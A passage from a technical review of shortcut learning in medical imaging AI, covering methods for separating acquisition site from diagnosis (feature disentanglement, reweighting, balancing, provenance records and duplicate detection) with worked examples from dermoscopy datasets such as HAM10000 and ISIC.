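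Random backgrounds that did not imitate skin tones worked about as well as those that did (81.6% against 81.0% accuracy on repainted images). Gradient reversal aimed at the brightness of the image border reached only 73.4%. An early version of the background method, which used a flat colour, reached 56.4%, perhaps because the model had learned to use that colour as a shortcut.

The test favours *CAMEO* because the researchers repainted the test images with the same procedure as the training images. On 100 real ISIC images of dark skin, *CAMEO*'s accuracy was 66%, compared with 64% without repainting, and a network trained on the full, unbalanced HAM10000 reached 82%. The study examined skin tone rather than clinic. Repainting could hide dark corners and rulers, but it deliberately leaves the lesion's pixels unchanged, including any device traces in them.

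### Splitting the features in two

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several training methods under the same conditions. Feature disentanglement divides a network's features into two parts, one to predict the disease and one to predict the confound, and penalises statistical dependence between them. Distance correlation and mutual information are two ways to measure this dependence. Distance correlation is zero only if the two parts are independent, while mutual information is estimated by a small additional network. They also tested an adversarial head with gradient reversal, and rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations of disease and confound.

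In the chest X-rays, the disease was fluid around the lungs and the confound was the patient's sex. In the eye scans, it was drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the confound was an artificial filter that removed a band of fine detail. The confound matched the disease label in 95% of the training images. The researchers then reversed the link in a test set, and also checked how accurately a simple classifier could recognise the confound from the disease features, where 50% is chance:

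| Training | X-rays: AUC, link reversed | X-rays: sex recognised | Eye scans: AUC, link reversed | Eye scans: filter recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial head | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial head and rebalancing | 0.72 | 61% | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 | 55% |
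| Mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 53% |

The adversarial head left a good deal of confound information in the features. This information can remain even when the head does no better than chance at the end of training, so researchers should train a new probe on the features to check. On the eye scans, rebalancing left even more confound information, but diagnostic performance was nearly as good, similar to the result for the balanced photoacoustic images.

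Rebalancing needs no new kind of network, and on the X-rays it did about as well as any of the more complicated methods. This agrees with what Compton and colleagues found with balanced chest X-ray sets. For the eye scans, adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98, although results for rebalancing alone varied widely between runs.

The benchmark did not include a real acquisition site. Its closest substitute, the filter, is a single, uniform change, whereas hospitals differ in many ways at once. The link between confound and disease was also very strong. In a third dataset, of handwritten digits, the methods made no substantial difference until the link reached 85%.

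### When site and diagnosis vary together

All methods that hide the device face the same limit on accuracy when clinics have different case mixes. In the 2019 ISIC set, about 18% of the Vienna group's images and 50% of Barcelona's show malignant lesions. If a network's features reveal nothing about the hospital, it must flag the same share of images from each as malignant. If it flags 34%, it flags at least 16 harmless lesions in every 100 from the Vienna group and misses at least 16 cancers in every 100 from Barcelona. No other share gives a lower total error on equal numbers of images from the two, so even a network that could recognise every cancer would get at least 16% of those images wrong.

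Researchers can avoid this by removing device information only among images with the same diagnosis, for example by training one device head on melanomas and another on harmless lesions. This still allows a perfect classifier, because features can differ between diagnoses as long as they don't differ between devices within a diagnosis. Rebalancing has much the same effect because it makes the diagnosis equally common at every site during training. This probably explains why distance correlation scored only 0.49 on the X-rays by itself but 0.85 with rebalancing.

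Even then, the method would erase real differences in how the disease looks. Melanomas found during monitoring at the Vienna follow-up clinic often lack the usual signs. If a network must produce the same features for these melanomas as for those in Vienna's current database, it may lose the information that distinguishes an early melanoma from a stable mole.

Both remedies need overlap, meaning images of each diagnosis from each site. In the benchmark, the 5% of training images that broke the pattern provided it. The first COVID-19 collections had no overlap, so a device label would have duplicated the diagnosis. With such data, an extra head would push the extractor to remove the information that the diagnosis head needs, and the result would depend on how the researchers weighted the two losses.

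More images from the same sources would not help, because a network that uses the lungs and one that uses a letter in the corner could have the same loss on every training image. Choosing between them requires either outside knowledge, such as the fact that a corner letter is not a symptom, or images with the combinations of site and diagnosis missing from the training data.

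## Building a pooled dataset that separates site from diagnosis

Before anyone trains a network, a curator can tabulate the images by site and diagnosis to find missing combinations. Ideally, every site contributes every diagnosis, in the same proportions as the other sites. The source-only baseline then has an AUC of 0.5, and identifying the site does not help a network predict the diagnosis.

HAM10000 has four sub-collections and seven diagnoses, so a table of sub-collection by diagnosis has 28 cells. Two are empty because neither the legacy slides nor the MoleMax images include any actinic keratoses or Bowen's disease, which the dataset groups as one diagnosis. Seven more hold fewer than 30 images, including the MoleMax cell for basal cell carcinoma, which holds two.

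### Reweighting the images

Reweighting keeps every image but changes how much each one counts in training. The weight is:

w = P(diagnosis) × P(site) / P(diagnosis, site)

Each P is a share of the whole dataset. The top line is the share of images that a cell would hold if site and diagnosis were unrelated, and the bottom line is the share that it actually holds. Melanomas make up 11.1% of HAM10000, MoleMax images 39.5% and MoleMax melanomas 0.24%, so each MoleMax melanoma gets a weight of about 18. The counts by Tschandl and colleagues give these weights:

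| Sub-collection | Melanomas | Melanomas if site and diagnosis were unrelated | Weight of each melanoma | Weight of each other lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, legacy | 67 | 49 | 0.73 | 1.05 |
| Vienna, current database | 680 | 374 | 0.55 | 1.11 |
| Vienna, MoleMax | 24 | 439 | 18.3 | 0.89 |
| Queensland | 342 | 251 | 0.73 | 1.05 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies each image's loss by its weight. Melanoma then accounts for 11.1% of the total weight in every sub-collection, so an image's source no longer predicts whether it shows melanoma.

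The drawback is that 24 melanoma images stand in for about 440 and carry 40% of the total melanoma weight. The 1,113 weighted melanomas have an effective sample size of about 146 equally weighted images, using a standard formula that divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. A network can memorise 24 images instead of learning what they have in common, and a wrong label on one of them would do as much damage as 18 ordinary label errors. For basal cell carcinoma, the two MoleMax images would each get a weight of about 101, and weighting cannot help at all when a site has no images of a diagnosis.

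Undersampling, which discards images until the proportions match, is limited by the same small cells. Melanomas make up about 18% of the images outside MoleMax. To reach that share within MoleMax, a curator would keep only about 110 of its 3,930 non-melanoma images and discard the rest, which is 38% of the whole dataset. Making the eight cells for melanoma and other lesions equal in size would leave 192 images.

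A curator who treats device, lighting and time period as part of the site captures more of the confound but divides the same melanomas among more site categories, leaving even fewer in each.

Neither method changes which lesions a clinic photographed. The 24 MoleMax melanomas come from a follow-up programme, where obvious melanomas are rare, and weighting those 24 more heavily does not add any obvious ones.

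### Why balanced counts can leave a dependence on site

Balancing can fail even when every cell is full. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that problems remain when a single image feature mixes the disease with a nuisance, the paper's term for a variable such as the device.

Suppose that melanomas are one unit darker than harmless lesions, and that camera B makes every picture one unit darker than camera A does. The recorded darkness is then:

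| Camera | Harmless lesion | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |

If the four cells hold equal numbers of images, the camera alone does not predict the diagnosis. A classifier that sees only the recorded darkness learns that 0 means harmless, 2 means melanoma, and 1 is equally likely to be either. But among the images with a darkness of 1, the camera perfectly predicts the diagnosis.

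The classifier's AUC on the balanced data is 0.875. With the same classifier and lesions, the AUC falls to 0.60 at a hospital where staff use camera A for 90% of melanomas and camera B for 90% of harmless lesions, and rises above 0.99 if the staff swap the cameras.

Balancing diagnoses across sites would be enough if a network could identify the site from the image and subtract its effect, or if the site affected only features unrelated to the disease. It may not be enough when the site is only partly identifiable from the image, as Compton and colleagues suggested for atelectasis.

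Puli and colleagues propose reweighting the data, then training the network to find features that, in the reweighted data, are independent of the nuisance both on their own and together with the diagnosis. In the example, this would be possible with a second measurement that the camera affects in the opposite direction, because adding the two measurements would cancel the camera's effect.

They tested the method on chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford, shrunk to 32×32 pixels. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from Boston and 90% of the healthy ones from Stanford, and the test set reversed this. The method used a four-pixel-wide strip around the edge of each image as the nuisance, instead of the hospital's name. An ordinary network was right 37% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, and the new method was right 61% of the time. The gain is large, but 61% is still poor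 for detecting pneumonia, and it reflects the combined effect of the reweighting and the extra training step.

The theory assumes that a disease looks the same at a given site regardless of how common it is there. A clinic that changes its referral rules would break that assumption. Puli and colleagues also note that undersampling does not work for a nuisance as detailed as a strip of pixels, since hardly any two images have the same strip.

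### Dropping or matching images

Dropping a source is the simplest alternative. Without MoleMax, HAM10000 would keep 1,089 of its 1,113 melanomas, and the AUC of the source-only baseline for melanoma would fall from 0.73 to 0.54. But the dataset would lose 55% of its nevi, including most of the atypical moles that doctors watch but do not remove. A classifier would then be trained on few of the lesions found in a follow-up clinic. Dropping MoleMax would also help much less with actinic keratoses and Bowen's disease, for which the baseline would still reach 0.78, because most of those images come from Queensland.

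Matching cases within a site protects better against confounding, but it uses up images quickly, as it did with the mouse skulls. It therefore suits a test set better than a training set.

### Photographing each lesion with several devices

If staff photograph every lesion with every device, device and diagnosis cannot be correlated. *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures* describes a study, POLARIS, that comes close to this design. At a private practice in Poznań, Poland, one investigator photographed consecutive lesions with seven commercial dermatoscopes, in polarised and non-polarised modes, using the same phone throughout, so that observers could rate how visible certain structures were. The lesions all showed structures dependent on polarised light, so they are not a representative sample for training a classifier.

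For a small number of melanomas photographed with MoleMax, HAM10000 includes a second picture from another device, linked to the original by a shared identifier. The HAM10000 paper mentions no second pictures of the monitored nevi, so these pairs could show how the device changes a network's score for a melanoma but not for a harmless mole.

A paired collection also needs repeat pictures taken with the same device. Young and colleagues measured the ordinary variation between photographs, and without repeats a researcher could mistake that variation for an effect of the dermatoscope.

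This design separates the device from the diagnosis but leaves the rest of the site unchanged, including the patients and the reasons for taking pictures. It also multiplies the time each patient spends under the camera, so it is more practical for a few hundred test lesions than for a training set.

### Recruiting patients under one protocol

Prospective recruitment lets researchers set the rules before any images are taken. The best public example for skin is MIDAS, which Chiou, Omiye and colleagues describe in *Multimodal Image Dataset for AI-based Skin Cancer (MIDAS) Benchmarking*. They enrolled 796 patients with 1,290 lesions at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic. Staff took a dermoscopic image of most lesions and ordinary photographs from 15 cm and 30 cm. Pathologists examined 1,046 of the lesions, and the other 244 served as controls.

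A common protocol makes images from different sites more alike but does not equalize the sites' case mix. Stanford enrolled 734 of the patients, mostly through general dermatology clinics, whereas Cleveland took part mainly as an expert melanoma centre. The public release contains only the Stanford images, so outside researchers cannot use it to compare the two sites.

MIDAS also has only 93 melanomas, about half of them confined to the outer layer of the skin, compared with 4,522 in the 2019 ISIC training set. That is still enough to reveal large problems. On MIDAS, one melanoma detector had an AUC of 0.82, slightly below its earlier 0.857, and caught 96.9% of melanomas. But its specificity was 13.1%, so it also flagged about 87% of harmless lesions. A shift in all the scores at a new site would produce this pattern, but so would the choice of lesions, because the analysis covered only those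 that a dermatologist had decided to biopsy.

*DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes an app used to standardise ordinary smartphone photographs at one Brazilian university hospital. The app prompts clinicians not to mark the skin before taking the photograph, helps them centre the lesion and sets a distance of about 5 cm. A small network checks each picture for blur and poor exposure and prompts the user to retake it if necessary. The app also stores the phone's model, operating system and camera details with each image, so researchers can tabulate device against diagnosis directly.

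After two years, the collection had 3,401 images and only 30 melanomas. Networks trained on an earlier Brazilian smartphone collection averaged 75% accuracy on that collection and 50% on the new images. Because all the new images come from one hospital, they can't be used to test whether site and diagnosis are separate, but they could serve as one well-documented site in a larger pooled dataset.

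### What skin datasets publish about their origin

Researchers cannot tabulate diagnosis by site for most published skin datasets. Daneshjou, Smith and colleagues reviewed 70 studies of AI for skin images in *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets* (2021). The studies used about 1.07 million images, 24% of them public. Some combined public and private sources without giving the number of images or diagnoses from each, and some did not name their sources. Of the 57 studies that developed a new algorithm, 14 tested it on images from a different source.

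In 36 of the 56 skin cancer studies, pathology had confirmed every malignant lesion. The others used weaker evidence for at least some of the lesions. Daneshjou and colleagues recommend that researchers report the hospital or clinic, the cameras, the processing steps and the labelling method.

The ISIC challenges released more metadata over time, but mainly about patients. Cassidy and colleagues report that the 2017 set included age and sex, the 2019 set added the lesion's position on the body and a lesion identifier, and the 2020 set added a patient identifier. These fields don't include the clinic, the device or the reason for the photograph. The images' origin can be partly recovered from the archive, where Cassidy and colleagues traced them to 18 sub-datasets. Six of these together contain exactly 33,126 images, the size of the 2020 training set.

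Published prose descriptions of a dataset's sources are better than nothing, but readers misread them. For example, the review by Daneshjou and colleagues reports that 2.0% of HAM10000 consists of Portuguese images from PH2, but PH2 is a separate dataset that the HAM10000 paper lists only for comparison.

A similar error appears in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, which describes the 2020 ISIC images as coming predominantly from Australia. According to the sub-dataset counts, Brisbane and Sydney supplied 31% of the training images and Sloan Kettering supplied 34%. If specialists make such errors when auditing data quality, each image needs a separate field recording its origin.

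### The SkinMap audit

The Global Atlas paper presents SkinMap, an audit of 30 public skin datasets with 1,145,893 distinct images. Many lacked basic information, so the team trained simple classifiers to infer it from the images. This raised the share of images with a geographic origin by 54.7 percentage points, so at least 54.7% of the images previously had no usable record of origin.

The classifiers predicted origin with an average F1 score of 0.86 on held-out images, compared with 0.06 for random guessing. They could do this without recognising equipment, because diagnoses, skin types and kinds of photograph also differ between regions.

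Curators balancing a dataset should not replace an image's recorded origin with a predicted one. The prediction depends on how the image looks, so its errors will fall on images that resemble those from another source. Balancing is most likely to leave a dependence on site in those images.

SkinMap also measured how similar the datasets are by comparing the averages and spread of their image features. Several pairs with different names were almost identical, including the web-collected sets CAN2000 and CAN5600. The 2017 ISIC set was very close to a Sloan Kettering collection. A researcher who trains on one dataset in such a pair and tests on the other may report an internal test as an external one.

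### Duplicates between releases

Duplicate images distort the table as well as the test. A curator who merged the 2018 and 2019 ISIC training sets without checking for duplicates would count every HAM10000 image twice and calculate the weights from the wrong totals.

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing files, and Cassidy and colleagues found 13,976 this way in the ISIC sets of 2016 to 2020. Some had different file names, and in at least one case the same image was in both the training set and the test set of the same year. Altered copies are harder to find. The 2019 training set has 2,074 files marked "downsampled", which the organisers did not explain. One had shrunk from 1504×1129 to 1024×768 pixels, but its file had nearly doubled in size because the new copy was less compressed. A network could treat the two versions as pictures from different devices. Four programs that search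 for similar images each ran for 72 hours on a random selection and found only false matches.

Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, found the same problem on a larger scale in 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. They shrank each scan to a 16×16×16 grid and recorded whether each block was brighter than the median, which gave a code of 4,096 zeros and ones. Scans with nearly identical codes are probably copies, even if their brightness differs.

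They found 118,487 duplicate pairs and removed 40,635 scans (7.2%). The codes alone found fewer than half of the pairs. The rest came from adjustments for particular datasets and from tracing reuse by hand. A manual check of 5,000 pairs confirmed 989 of the 1,000 that the method had flagged, but found 974 duplicates among the 4,000 it had not flagged, so the number of pairs found is a minimum.

The codes might work less well on skin images because many show a dark patch in the middle of a paler square. The false matches in the ISIC search are consistent with this. Lesion identifiers that stay the same across releases would be more reliable.

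Kirchhoff and colleagues also propose a short machine-readable record called MAP. It lists a collection's source datasets, whether each is a full or partial copy, how it derives from earlier datasets, what processing it went through and how the curators handled duplicates. Because MAP describes whole datasets, a reader could use it to learn that two collections share images, but not that one clinic supplied almost no melanomas. A pooled skin dataset would also need counts by site and diagnosis.

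### Privacy and cost

Hospitals have reasons to withhold provenance. A named clinic, an exact date, an age and a rare diagnosis may together identify a patient. Chiou and colleagues also mention the extra burden on the clinic, the work of annotating images, and privacy policies and incentives that favour keeping data in-house.

Researchers can get much of the benefit of site labels without knowing the hospitals' names. With a code such as "site 3", they can calculate a source-only baseline, a within-site AUC or a set of weights, and hold a site out of training. The codes need to stay the same across releases so researchers can tell when two datasets share a clinic. Broad time periods can replace dates. Where images cannot leave the hospital, curators could still publish the counts by site and diagnosis, grouping very small cells if necessary.

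Researchers can't tell from a site code whether a link between site and diagnosis would hold elsewhere. That depends on the type of clinic and the reason for the photograph, which a curator can usually describe without identifying anyone. Leaving out the site also gives less protection than it seems to, because a network can often infer the site from the pixels. It mainly prevents researchers from measuring the site's effect.

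Provenance is easiest to record when someone takes the picture, as the *DermAI* app does automatically. Reconstructing it later means searching old slides, presentations and device databases, and some of it will be lost. Kirchhoff and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, which may include medical ones, to address how they collected their data and where it came from.

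### A sample provenance table

The table below shows what a pooled skin dataset could publish for each source, using HAM10000 as an example. The entries come from the description by Tschandl and colleagues, and "Not stated" marks details their paper doesn't give. The dataset would also record a source identifier, device, light setting, label source, and lesion and patient identifiers for each image, so that users could rebuild the table after removing duplicates or choosing a subset.

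| Field | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-collection | Vienna, legacy | Vienna, current database | Vienna, MoleMax | Queensland |
| Site code | A | A | A | B |
| Type of clinic | Referral centre | Referral centre | Referral centre, follow-up programme | Primary care skin cancer practice |
| Period | Before digital cameras | From 2005 | From 2015 | 2008 to May 2017 |
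| Device | Heine Dermaphot | DermLite FOTO, a few Heine Delta 20 | MoleMax HD | DermLite Fluid or DL3, not stated for each image |
| Light | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Non-polarised for the Fluid, not stated for the DL3 |
| Reason for imaging | Teaching and archiving | Partly teaching, otherwise not stated | Monitoring of high-risk patients | Clinical work-up |
| Inclusion rule | Not stated | Not stated | Nevi stable for over 1.5 years, other benign lesions by expert agreement, removed lesions with a pathology report | Pathology report |
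| Diagnoses from pathology | 100% | 77.1% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Processing | Film scan, manual crop, contrast and colour correction | Colour and brightness correction where needed | Manual crop, conversion to square pixels, colour and brightness correction where needed | Extraction from presentations, colour and brightness correction where needed |
| Known overlap | None stated | Second pictures of some MoleMax melanomas | Some melanomas also in source 2 | None stated |
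| Melanomas / all images | 67 / 439 | 680 / 3,363 | 24 / 3,954 | 342 / 2,259 |
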